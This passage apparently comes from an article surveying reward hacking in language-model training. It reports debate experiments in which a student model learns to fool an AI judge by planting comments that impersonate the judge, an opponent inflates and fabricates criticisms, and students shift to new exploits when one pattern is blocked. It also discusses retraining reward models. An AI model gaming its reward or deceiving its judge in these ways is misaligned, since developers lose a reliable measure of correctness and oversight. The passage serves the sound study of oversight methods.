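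Without an opponent, the student learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to whether the answers were right. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With an opponent, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

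Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A student trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference. The steadiness may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Students fooled this judge faster. With the weakened judge, letting the student reply to the criticism raised accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary judge with a single round of criticism. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

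The opponent can exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to a fooled judge unless the developer restricts the players. Even with a word limit, the opponent facing the weakened judge often invented quotations and accused the student of mistakes it hadn't made.

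They also found that the model exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it scored one at a time. The judge often chose between the two for reasons unrelated to correctness. Comparing pairs is common practice, and Constitutional AI does it with responses to harmful prompts.

Debate has not had a comparable test on refusals, where it might have a different side effect. The opponent gets more reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a good one. In the math experiments, it was told to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. In safety training, it would have the same incentive to make harmless answers look dangerous, and the student's safest response might be to refuse. Math also has a correct answer that limits how much a false criticism can mislead the judge, while people often disagree about whether an answer is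 harmful.

### Fixed critics and critics that adapt

A fixed critic has the same gaps throughout training, so the student can collect rewards from one gap for hundreds of steps. This is why the rate at which it collects them predicts when exploiting the gap will become its dominant behavior. If the critic changes in response to what the student writes, the gap may close before then.

Closing one gap at a time does little to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and each time the student exploited another. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern the student had originally exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the student would exploit in three of the four runs.

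Developers can instead retrain the reward model on the student's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve under simplifying assumptions. If the student covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score is

$$R(d)=d\,\big(a-b\log d+b\log k\big)$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. Going from one stage to four adds $1.39\,bd$, and going from four to 16 adds the same amount again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but helps less each time.

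The debate opponent is another way to adapt the criticism to the student. The judge is fixed, but the opponent keeps learning from the student's current solutions, so the criticism the judge receives changes. In preliminary experiments with an opponent that did not learn, debate worked no better than training without an opponent.

A critic that adapts still needs a reliable source of corrections. In Constitutional AI, the reward comes from a preference model trained on an AI judge's labels, so a gap can arise in either the preference model or the judge. If the preference model accepts something the judge would have rejected, fresh labels from the judge can correct it. But if the judge itself labels a phishing email acceptable when it is presented as staff training, every new set of labels will repeat the mistake. To close that gap, a person or a judge with different gaps has to review what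 the student has started to write.
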